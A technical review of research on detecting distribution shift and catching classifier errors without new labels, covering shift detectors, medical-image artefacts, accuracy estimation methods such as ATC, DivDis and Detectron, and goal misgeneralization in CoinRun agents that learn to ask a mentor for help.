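The shift towards women would have raised the grading network's accuracy, so an alarm would not have indicated a problem. Rabanser and colleagues found similar cases. They trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from one range of angles and tested it on photographs from the opposite side. Their shift-detection tests detected the change, but accuracy did not fall. The tests also detected a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, although the two sets should be random samples of the same data. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open, a difference that was also harmless.

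Rabanser and colleagues propose separating harmful shifts from harmless ones by having a person label the images that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as new. If the original classifier gets many of them wrong, the shift is probably harmful. In their experiments, this required labeling only 0.1% to 1% of the images in the sample. But the check can exaggerate the harm. If $r$ fell only from 0.9 to 0.8 in the bird example, the images most typical of the new batch would be birds on the wrong background. The original classifier would get all of them wrong, although its accuracy on the whole batch would still be 80%.

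Detectors that score one image at a time also react to harmless changes. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that recognised an ostrich with almost 100% confidence in the original photograph and 98% confidence in a zoomed-in version. Three newer detectors rated the original as more familiar than 99% of a collection of unknown objects. One of them, the energy score, rated the zoomed-in version above only 84% of that collection, and the other two rated it above about 62%.

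That collection is ImageNet-OOD, which Li and colleagues also used. Yang and colleagues built it to test semantic shift with as little covariate shift as possible. They took 31,807 images from ImageNet-21K and spent 20 hours selecting 637 classes that people would not confuse with the familiar classes. They tested nine detectors on 13 networks. The table gives average results for four of the detectors.

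| AUROC (%) | Unknown objects against ordinary photographs | Unknown objects against sketches of known objects | Wrong answers against right ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8 | 46.4 | 86.9 |
| Energy | 79.9 | 39.9 | 83.1 |
| ViM | 79.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8 | 30.7 | 65.9 |

All the figures for sketches are below 50%, so the detectors tended to rank a sketch of a known object as more suspicious than a photograph of an unknown one. Yang and colleagues conclude that modern detectors respond more to covariate shift than to semantic shift. They found the same tendency on another set of artistic images, even after adjusting for how far each group lay from the familiar photographs.

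Detectors are sometimes right to flag sketches, since the classifiers often get them wrong. When Yang and colleagues combined sketches with unknown objects and tested how well the detectors found wrong answers, MSP reached an AUROC of 76.8%. Mahalanobis reached 51.0%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, so its scores reflected the style of the images and had almost no relation to whether the answers were right.

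Part of the detectors' response to style does not depend on what the network learned. Yang and colleagues also ran the detectors on networks with random weights, for which no image is more familiar than any other. The detectors still scored blurred images as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar.

MSP, the oldest and simplest of these detectors, was the best at finding errors (last column of the table). A detector that uses the largest logit was slightly better than MSP at separating unknown objects from ordinary photographs (80.5% against 79.8%) but worse at finding errors (84.1% against 86.9%). It ranked the unknown objects much as MSP did, and its advantage came from giving higher scores to familiar images that the classifier got wrong. Accepting those images improves a detector's result on an OOD benchmark, but an error monitor should reject them.

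### Medical images with and without the artefact

Anthony and Kamnitsas tested whether the best detector of unfamiliar images is also the best detector of errors. They used 250 photographs of skin lesions with a ruler in view and 228 breast ultrasound scans with annotations. They trained networks on images without these artefacts, then edited all 478 images by hand, covering each artefact with pixels from elsewhere in the same image. They avoided generative models, which might have added something unfamiliar or changed the correct diagnosis. Comparing a network's answers on the original and edited versions shows how the artefact affects its diagnosis.

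In some cases, the artefact led the network to a confident prediction, with logits as large as those for ordinary images. Anthony and Kamnitsas show this with individual photographs and don't report how often it happened, but the detection results suggest it was not unusual. On the skin photographs, MSP had an AUROC of 49.3%, so the network was about as confident with a ruler in view as without one.

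They tested 16 detectors on two tasks: separating images with artefacts from those without, and separating wrong diagnoses from right ones. These are the results for ResNet-18 with MSP (which they call maximum class probability) and the Mahalanobis score.

| AUROC (%) | Breast, finding artefacts | Breast, finding errors | Skin, finding artefacts | Skin, finding errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55.8 | 66.3 | 49.3 | 64.0 |
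| Mahalanobis | 77.1 | 52.7 | 76.9 | 62.1 |

On the breast scans, Mahalanobis was much better than MSP at finding annotations but worse at finding wrong diagnoses, where it barely beat chance. On the skin photographs, it was almost as good as MSP at finding errors, although the gap was wider with a second network, VGG16 (57.8% for Mahalanobis against 62.0% for MSP). Neither detector was good at finding errors on either set.

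The breast results are somewhat uncertain because only about 55 scans without annotations were available for testing. Also, 23% of scans without annotations had no lesion, compared with only 3% of annotated scans, so the Mahalanobis distances may partly reflect lesions. This could inflate the method's score for detecting annotations, but it wouldn't explain why the same distances were so poor at identifying errors.

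A likelier explanation is that Anthony and Kamnitsas measured the distance at an early layer, where rulers and similar marks are easiest to detect but there may be little information about the diagnosis. But they say that distance was a poor guide to errors at every layer they used.

They then discarded every prediction whose score fell below a threshold. Using MSP made the remaining diagnoses more accurate but hardly changed the share of images with artefacts. Using Mahalanobis left fewer images with artefacts, but the remaining diagnoses could be less accurate than before, even on ordinary images. Applying Mahalanobis first and MSP second made the remaining diagnoses more accurate and left fewer that depended on artefacts.

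Using both detectors rejects more predictions. If each keeps 75% of ordinary images and their rejections are independent, together they keep 56%, and doctors would have to review the other 44% themselves. Anthony and Kamnitsas consider the more reliable diagnoses worth the extra rejections. That seems reasonable for a clinic with enough doctors, but less so for a screening programme meant to reduce doctors' workload.

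The edited images also support their objection that a monitor can get credit for accepting diagnoses that are right only because of an artefact. Such diagnoses were more common among the images with artefacts that MSP accepted than in the original set.

More recent work by the same research group also found only a weak link between how easily a shift is detected and how much harm it does. Anthony and colleagues compared how much each ink colour reduced a skin classifier's accuracy with how well the Mahalanobis method detected it. The correlation was only 0.39, and it was calculated from few colours. Purple ink lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink by 9, although both were harder to detect than red.

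### What a perfect detector would miss

The failures of MSP and Mahalanobis may only mean that current detectors are poor. Guérin and colleagues therefore simulated a perfect detector, using their knowledge of which images came from the familiar dataset. They ran it on 27 combinations of familiar and unfamiliar data, with two networks for each, and counted how many of the networks' errors it caught.

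When the unfamiliar images showed new classes, the perfect detector caught less than 93% of the errors in the median case. The rest were mistakes on familiar images. It caught a smaller share when the shift came from blur, pixelation, changes in brightness, or deliberate attacks on the network. In those cases, it also rejected many correct answers.

These figures depend on how common unfamiliar images are. Suppose a classifier gets 7% of 10,000 familiar images wrong, or 700. If 10,000 images of new classes also arrive, a perfect shift detector catches 10,000 of the 10,700 errors, or 93%. If only 1,000 arrive, it catches 1,000 of 1,700, or 59%. In most deployments, unfamiliar inputs are probably much rarer than in benchmarks, so even a perfect shift detector might catch only a minority of the errors.

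Guérin and colleagues also ranked six real detectors by how well they found unfamiliar images and by how well they found errors, and the two rankings differed. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* draws on their work when it calls OOD detection a rough proxy for model errors at best.

Small changes can make a shift detector more useful as an error monitor. Guérin and colleagues tested a detector that draws boxes around the feature vectors of the training images and flags any input that falls outside them. When they left out the training images that the network had misclassified, the boxes became tighter, and the share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77% with almost no loss of precision. Averly and Chao suggest setting the threshold to accept 95% of the familiar images that the classifier gets right, instead of 95% of all familiar images. Misclassified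 images usually have lower scores, so this threshold is stricter and also catches more unknown objects.

Another option is to check whether the internal features the network needs for its task are active. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes this for software that guides aircraft to a runway. The network can produce a confident estimate from a valid-looking image even when those features are absent, and the monitor would then discard the estimate. A similar monitor for bird classification could reject a "waterbird" label when no bird-related feature was active. But someone would first have to establish which features the network uses and confirm that they are the right ones. If the network had learned to use water and nobody noticed, the monitor would accept the label because the water feature was active.

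### Unfamiliar tests with familiar shortcuts

Developers often test a model on data from a new source to see whether it relies on shortcuts. This works only if the shortcut fails on the new data. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) examined this for language models that answer a question by selecting words from a passage. The models were trained only on SQuAD, a widely used set of such questions. One known shortcut is to choose an answer close to words that appear in both the passage and the question.

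For each of five known shortcuts, they divided SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it can't, and measured how much lower accuracy was on the second group. They ranked the models by this drop and, separately, by their accuracy on five other datasets that researchers use as OOD tests. Kendall's $\tau$ measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if the rankings order every pair of models the same way and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs.

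They also trained a new model on each dataset to find out whether it would learn the same shortcuts.

| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking ($\tau$) | Average drop without shortcuts, after training on this dataset (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | above 0.8 | 15.3 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1 |
| SQuAD (the familiar data) | 0.70 | 3.2 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2 |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 3.2 |

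For the fifth OOD test, AdversarialQA, $\tau$ was a little under 0.8 and the drop was 2.8%. Natural Questions and SearchQA were much worse indicators of reliance on shortcuts than ordinary SQuAD questions. The model with the best score on Natural Questions or NewsQA could rely on shortcuts 23% more than the least reliant model.

The last column shows that the datasets used as OOD tests contain the same kinds of shortcut as SQuAD, some of them to a much greater degree. A question from SearchQA may be unfamiliar in style, yet the model can still use the shortcut to find the answer. As with the gull from the new camera, there is a shift but no error. A developer who sees high accuracy on many such questions could conclude that the model no longer needs the shortcut.

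Shared shortcuts explain only part of the result. TriviaQA contains them to almost the same degree as SearchQA, yet it revealed them better than any other test. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that unusual formatting in SearchQA and Natural Questions distorted the rankings. They studied one task and five shortcuts, so other tasks may give different results.

### When a shift alarm is still useful

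An imperfect warning can be worth having if errors cost much more than review. Suppose that missing a harmful shift costs 200 times as much as investigating an alarm. Investigating is then worthwhile if more than one alarm in 200 reveals a harmful shift. A weekly two-sample test at the usual 5% significance level would produce two or three false alarms a year by chance. Harmless shifts would add more, but a hospital or factory could probably investigate them all.

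Manufacturers of medical devices have to monitor their products after approval, usually without knowing the correct diagnoses, and Koch and colleagues recommend their tests for this. Approval depends on the accuracy measured during validation. If the patients have changed, that measurement may no longer apply, even if the new accuracy is just as good. An alarm is therefore a reason to measure accuracy again.

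The case for flagging individual shifted inputs is strongest when the danger comes from new classes. A classifier with no boat class mislabels every boat, so each boat the detector flags is an error caught. The case is weaker when rejecting a prediction can cause harm. For example, a landing system that discards a correct estimate of the runway's position may have no other estimate to use.

If reviewers examine only flagged inputs, they will never see the gulls on land, so they should spend some of their time checking predictions on unflagged inputs. In the bird batch, checking ten random answers would almost certainly show that accuracy had dropped sharply, while a test on the classifier's outputs would find no difference however many images it used.

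## Can confident errors be found without new labels?

Labels for new data are expensive because someone has to identify the bird or confirm the diagnosis. Developers would like to check whether a model is still accurate using only unlabelled inputs. No method can do this for every kind of shift, because the same inputs can have different correct labels. Developers can still estimate accuracy if they can make assumptions about how the data changed. Otherwise, they may need only a few labels.

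### One batch of photographs, two possible accuracies

Suppose every waterbird in the training photographs is on water and every landbird is on land. One network has learned to use only the bird and another only the background, and both label every training photograph correctly. In a new batch, 90% of the birds are on the opposite background. The training data don't determine whether "waterbird" means a kind of bird or any bird photographed on water.

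| Accuracy on the new batch | Bird network | Background network |
|---|---|---|
| If the label follows the bird | 100% | 10% |
| If the label follows the background | 10% | 100% |

Both rows have the same training data and new photographs, so no calculation on them can determine which row is true. A person who knows what "waterbird" means can choose immediately, but that knowledge doesn't come from the data.

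Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Let $p_s(x,y)$ be the distribution of inputs and labels in training, and $p_t(x)$ the distribution of the new inputs. Even if we know both exactly, we can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new inputs only if these two distributions uniquely determine $p_t(y\mid x)$, the correct labels of the new inputs.

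To prove this, suppose two versions of $p_t(y\mid x)$, A and B, are both possible and differ on some inputs. A classifier that gives each of these inputs the label that is less likely under A than under B has a higher error under A, although the inputs are the same. For a two-class problem, finding the accuracy of any classifier is therefore as hard as finding the correct labels.

### What an assumption about the shift provides

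Under covariate shift, the correct labels for a given input stay the same. If the new inputs also resemble ones that occurred in training, developers can reuse their old labels by giving each old example a weight:

$$\text{error}=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim p_s}\left[\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}\,\mathbb 1[f(x)\neq y]\right]$$

In the earlier case, $r$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so birds on the wrong background go from 10% of the images to 90%. Each old example of these therefore gets a weight of 9. The background network gets all of them wrong, so its estimated error is 0.1 × 9 = 90%, which matches its actual error after the shift.

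This works only if the weights reflect how often each kind of bird appears on each background. One method that Garg and colleagues tested computes the weights from the classifier's confidence. The background network's outputs look the same in both batches, so every weight would be 1 and the estimated accuracy would stay at 90%. If no bird in training was on the wrong background, weighting can't help, because there are no such examples to weight.

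Under label shift, the classes become more or less common but look the same as before. Assuming label shift rather than another kind of shift can change the accuracy estimated from the same data. Suppose a classifier labels a bird a waterbird if the photograph contains water and a landbird otherwise. In training, half of the birds are waterbirds, and 90% of waterbirds and 30% of landbirds are on water, so accuracy is 80%. Later, the share of photographs with water rises from 60% to 78%. If this happened because waterbirds became more common, they now make up 80% of the birds, and accuracy has risen to 86%. If instead photographs with and without water are each as likely as before to show a waterbird, accuracy has fallen to about 78%.

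Garg and colleagues prove the same point with Gaussian inputs and conclude that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

They also propose a practical method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC). The developer takes labelled images from the training distribution and chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of images below it equals the classifier's error rate on them. The share of new images below that threshold is the estimated error rate on the new images.

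ATC can succeed where average confidence fails. In the earlier example, the classifier always predicted the label matching the background, with 99% confidence when bird and background agreed and 70% when they conflicted. At $r=0.9$, it gets 10% of images wrong, so ATC sets its threshold between 70% and 99%. At $r=0.1$, 90% of images fall below that threshold, and ATC correctly estimates an accuracy of 10%. Average confidence would give an estimate of 73%.

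Garg and colleagues prove that this holds more generally in a simplified problem with one core feature and one shortcut. The classifier must give some weight to the core feature in the right direction. If it also relies on the shortcut in the usual direction, all its errors and all its scores below the threshold occur on images where the shortcut misleads. A change in $r$ changes the size of this group but not the images in it, so the threshold remains right. The guarantee fails if the core feature also changes. For example, if the new birds were less distinctive than the old ones, ATC would overestimate accuracy.

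The guarantee also doesn't cover a network that ignores the bird completely. If that network's confidence depended on the amount of water, about 10% of the images would fall below the threshold in both batches. ATC would estimate 90% accuracy when the true figure was 10%.

In experiments without a planted shortcut, ATC was often accurate. For new versions of ImageNet, its estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. It did much worse when familiar classes contained kinds of object absent from training. On one such set, of non-living things, its average error was 18.3 points, though every other method did worse.

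One of those other methods trains two networks from different random starting points and estimates the error rate as the share of inputs on which they disagree. Like an ordinary ensemble, this fails if both networks learned to use the background, because the estimated error would then be zero. Developers therefore need a way to make the networks learn different features.

### A conflict without a winner

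Suppose a developer does have one network that uses the bird and one that uses the background. At $r=0.9$ they disagree on 10% of the training images, and at $r=0.1$ they disagree on 90% of the new images. The developer can see this increase without labels, and it is strong evidence that something relevant has changed.

But the disagreement doesn't show which network is right. The old labels provide a clue, because in the 10% of training images where the networks disagree, the label always matches the bird. This favours the bird network if the labels are reliable and still mean the same thing. A developer who thought those labels were mistakes could reach the opposite conclusion. If the training images included no such exceptions, the labels would provide no clue.

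### Training for disagreement

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) describe a method for this situation, DivDis, in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. One of their motivating examples is a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain to treat it. A classifier can learn to look for the drain and then miss untreated patients.

DivDis trains one network with several final layers, called heads, each of which makes its own prediction. Every head has to fit the labelled training data, while another term in the loss pushes the heads apart on unlabelled data from the new setting. With weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the loss is

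$$L=\sum_i\left(C_i+\lambda_2 R_i\right)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I_{ij}$$

Here $C_i$ is the cross-entropy of head $i$ on the training labels, and $R_i$ is a penalty that stops the head from giving nearly all the new images the same label. $I_{ij}$ is the mutual information between the predictions of heads $i$ and $j$ on the new data, a measure of how much one prediction reveals about the other.

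Under the simpler objective of maximising disagreement, a head could just output the opposite of another head's answer while using the same feature. Minimising mutual information penalises this as much as complete agreement, because each prediction still reveals the other.

This choice also makes new data in which the shortcut is uninformative better for training than data in which it is reversed. With equally common classes, two heads that both use the background have a mutual information of 0.69. A bird head and a background head have zero at $r=0.5$, so the loss strongly favours them. At $r=0.1$ they have 0.37, because they then usually predict opposite classes. DivDis would still favour this pair over two background heads, but less strongly.

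Once the heads differ, the developer labels the new images on which their predictions differ most and keeps the head that gets the most of these right. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels by default. The developer can also look at which part of a training image each head relies on. This requires no new labels, but someone must know which part should matter.

They tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds with no exceptions in training. The unlabelled images did include birds on unusual backgrounds.

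| Method, with two heads or networks | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8 |
| Ordinary ensemble, keeping the better network | 36.0 |
| DivDis | 82.4 |

Labels help little when both networks have learned much the same thing, as the middle row shows. In tests without exceptions, DivDis with 4 new labels also did better than two methods that used up to 128 new labels for further training.

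DivDis needs unlabelled data in which the features don't always occur together, and training data that more than one rule can fit. If many training examples broke the link between background and label, a head that used only the background would no longer fit the labels well. DivDis also did less well on ordinary CelebA, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. *Just Train Twice*, a method that retrains on the examples the first model got wrong, reached 81.1% when developers could tune it with group labels, but only 40.6% when they could not.

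### Testing whether a shift is harmful

DivDis is a method for finding a better classifier. Detectron, the test introduced in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022), uses disagreement to check whether a classifier already in use is still trustworthy.

1. Start with the deployed classifier and a small batch of new, unlabelled inputs. Train a copy of the classifier to keep fitting the training labels but to disagree with the original on the new inputs.
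2. Set aside the inputs on which the copy disagrees, and train another copy to disagree on the rest. Use up to five copies and record the share of inputs on which at least one disagreed.
3. Repeat the whole procedure on 100 random batches of familiar inputs that the classifier did not train on.
4. Raise an alarm if the share for the new batch is higher than for 95% of the familiar batches.

The idea is that the training data determine the right answer for familiar inputs, so a copy can't easily disagree there without getting worse, but it has more freedom on unfamiliar inputs. Ginsberg and colleagues give each new input a weight of $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the batch size, so that the training labels stay the priority. With ten inputs, disagreeing on all of them counts for 10/11 as much as one training example. They also stop training if accuracy on familiar data drops by more than 5%, because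 a large enough network would eventually learn to disagree on anything.

A variant of the test uses the entropy of the copies' average prediction instead of counting disagreements. The table compares this variant with a softmax test, like the one Rabanser and colleagues favoured, and with a test that uses the entropy of an ordinary ensemble. All three have a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Shift detected (%) | Detectron, 10 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs | Softmax, 10 inputs | Softmax, 50 inputs | Ensemble, 10 inputs | Ensemble, 50 inputs |
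|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version of CIFAR-10 | 35 | 92 | 7 | 12 | 33 | 68 |
| Tissue samples from a new hospital | 97 | 100 | 16 | 87 | 14 | 82 |
| Heart patients from other countries | 45 | 100 | 13 | 46 | 13 | 64 |

All three shifts were harmful. Accuracy fell from 87% to 77% on the photographs and from 93% to 81% on the tissue samples, and the heart classifier's AUROC fell from 88% to 70%. Detectron needed far fewer inputs than the softmax test. The comparison on heart patients is less clear because Detectron used decision trees there, while the other two tests used neural networks. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) builds on Detectron because Detectron needs little tuning and outperforms similar tests when there are fewer than 100 inputs.

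On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the remaining inputs rose after each round, so the copies tended to disagree first on inputs that the classifier got wrong. Detectron may therefore help locate errors as well as detect a shift.

Ginsberg and colleagues call a shift harmful if several models that do well on familiar data disagree more often on the new data. This definition doesn't use the classifier's errors, which they couldn't measure without labels. They also assume covariate shift, so their method, Detectron, isn't designed to detect a change in what the labels mean.

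The bird example shows when this definition matches real harm. Suppose the deployed network uses only the background and $r$ was 0.9 in training. A copy that switched to the bird would fit the training labels better and disagree on 90% of the new images, so Detectron could raise a justified alarm. If the deployed network uses the bird, a copy could disagree that often only by switching to the background. That would lower its accuracy on familiar images by 10 points, and training would stop before that happened. But at $r=0.98$ the switch would lower accuracy by only 2 points, so Detectron might raise an alarm about a network that was right every time.

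Detectron also depends on the copies being able to find another feature. If the network can't represent the bird, no copy can switch to it. Ginsberg and colleagues acknowledge that the test may miss harmful shifts when the type of model is too limited. They did not test Detectron with a planted shortcut.

### What a few labels add

Suppose a developer checks ten random answers from a model that was 90% accurate in testing. If it is still 90% accurate, the chance that five or fewer are right is

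$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{10}{k}\,0.9^{k}\,0.1^{10-k}\approx 0.0016$$

Such a result would be strong evidence that accuracy has dropped. The calculation assumes only that the sample is random and the labels are correct, so it applies to any kind of shift.

| True accuracy | Chance that five or fewer of ten are right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.16% |
| 80% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 62% |
| 10% | over 99.9% |

Ten labels are enough to detect a collapse like the one in the bird batch, but not a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%. With 100 labels, a developer could investigate whenever 84 or fewer answers were right. This would catch a fall to 80% about 87% of the time and cause a false alarm about 4% of the time when accuracy was still 90%.

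Labeling images on which two networks disagree is a more efficient way to choose between them than labeling random images. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) describes active learning algorithms, which choose what to label, that request a label only when the rules that still fit the data disagree. If a bird network and a background network disagree on 10% of images, a random sample of ten has about a 35% chance of including no disagreement. A single label on a disagreement is enough to identify the better network, provided that the label is right and one of the two networks is always correct.

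However, these labels provide no information about images on which the networks agree. Both networks might call a boat on a lake a waterbird, one because of the water and the other because the prow resembles a bill. A developer who labelled only disagreements would never find this error, so some of the labels should go to random images.

### Agents that ask for help

An agent can learn the wrong goal, much as a classifier can learn the wrong feature. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts on the left and has to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the coin was elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, which suggests they had learned to move right.

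Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether such an agent could avoid this by asking for help when uncertain. Whenever it asked, a second agent that had trained on levels with the coin in random places chose the next move. They ran each experiment on 1,000 levels.

They first used five measures of the agent's uncertainty about its next move, including the highest probability and the entropy. With each measure, the agent reached the coin more often than it did alone. But it mostly asked for help at the far right wall, after it had mistakenly passed the coin, and rarely at the coin itself.

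An anomaly detector did better than the uncertainty measures, especially when it used the agent's internal features instead of the raw image. But asking for help at random moments worked about as well as the detector and significantly better than the uncertainty measures. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because random requests also come early in the level, when the helper can still lead the agent to the coin.

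To find out how much better the timing could be, they trained two controllers on the changed levels themselves to decide when to ask. Both did far better than asking at random times. The table shows how often each asked.

| Input to the controller | Requests with the coin in view | Requests without the coin in view |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

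The controller given the raw image learned to request help when the coin appeared. The controller given the agent's features mostly requested help near ledges, where the coin often was. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin, which would explain why neither its uncertainty nor its features were useful as a warning. The evidence is indirect, because requesting help near ledges may have been easier to learn than detecting a weak signal of the coin in the features. It also comes from only one game and one training algorithm.

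More varied training reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find it anywhere. Another approach is to keep training on the changed levels without using their rewards, much as DivDis uses unlabelled images. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent trained this way that went back for the coin in a situation where a standard agent got stuck.

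### Predicting failure during training

Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, tested whether the course of training can warn developers that a model will fail before they deploy it. Monin trained many small convolutional networks to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using images in which a coloured pixel in the corner always matched the label. Monin compared the networks' accuracy on images with and without the pixel, and counted a network as degraded once the gap had exceeded 5 percentage points almost continuously for 90 training steps.

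A simple statistical model then predicted whether this would begin within the next 200 steps. It used nine measurements from the previous 100 steps, including the loss, the network's confidence and the size of its weight changes, but nothing from the images without the pixel. On a test with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, it was right 74% of the time for new networks from the same experiment, and 71% to 72% in two repetitions. A model that used only how long training had lasted was right 50% of the time. The false warning rate was about 3% for networks that never degraded.

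The predictions' accuracy fell to 58% on another type of network. A version that used only confidence and entropy reached 65%. Monin also left out networks that degraded very early, so the results apply only where there was time for a warning.

The method needs no labels from the new setting when it makes a prediction, but Monin had to use labelled images without the pixel to teach it to recognise failure. The limit that Garg and colleagues proved also still applies. If the pixel were the true basis of the labels and the digit were only correlated with it, training would look the same and the warning would be wrong.
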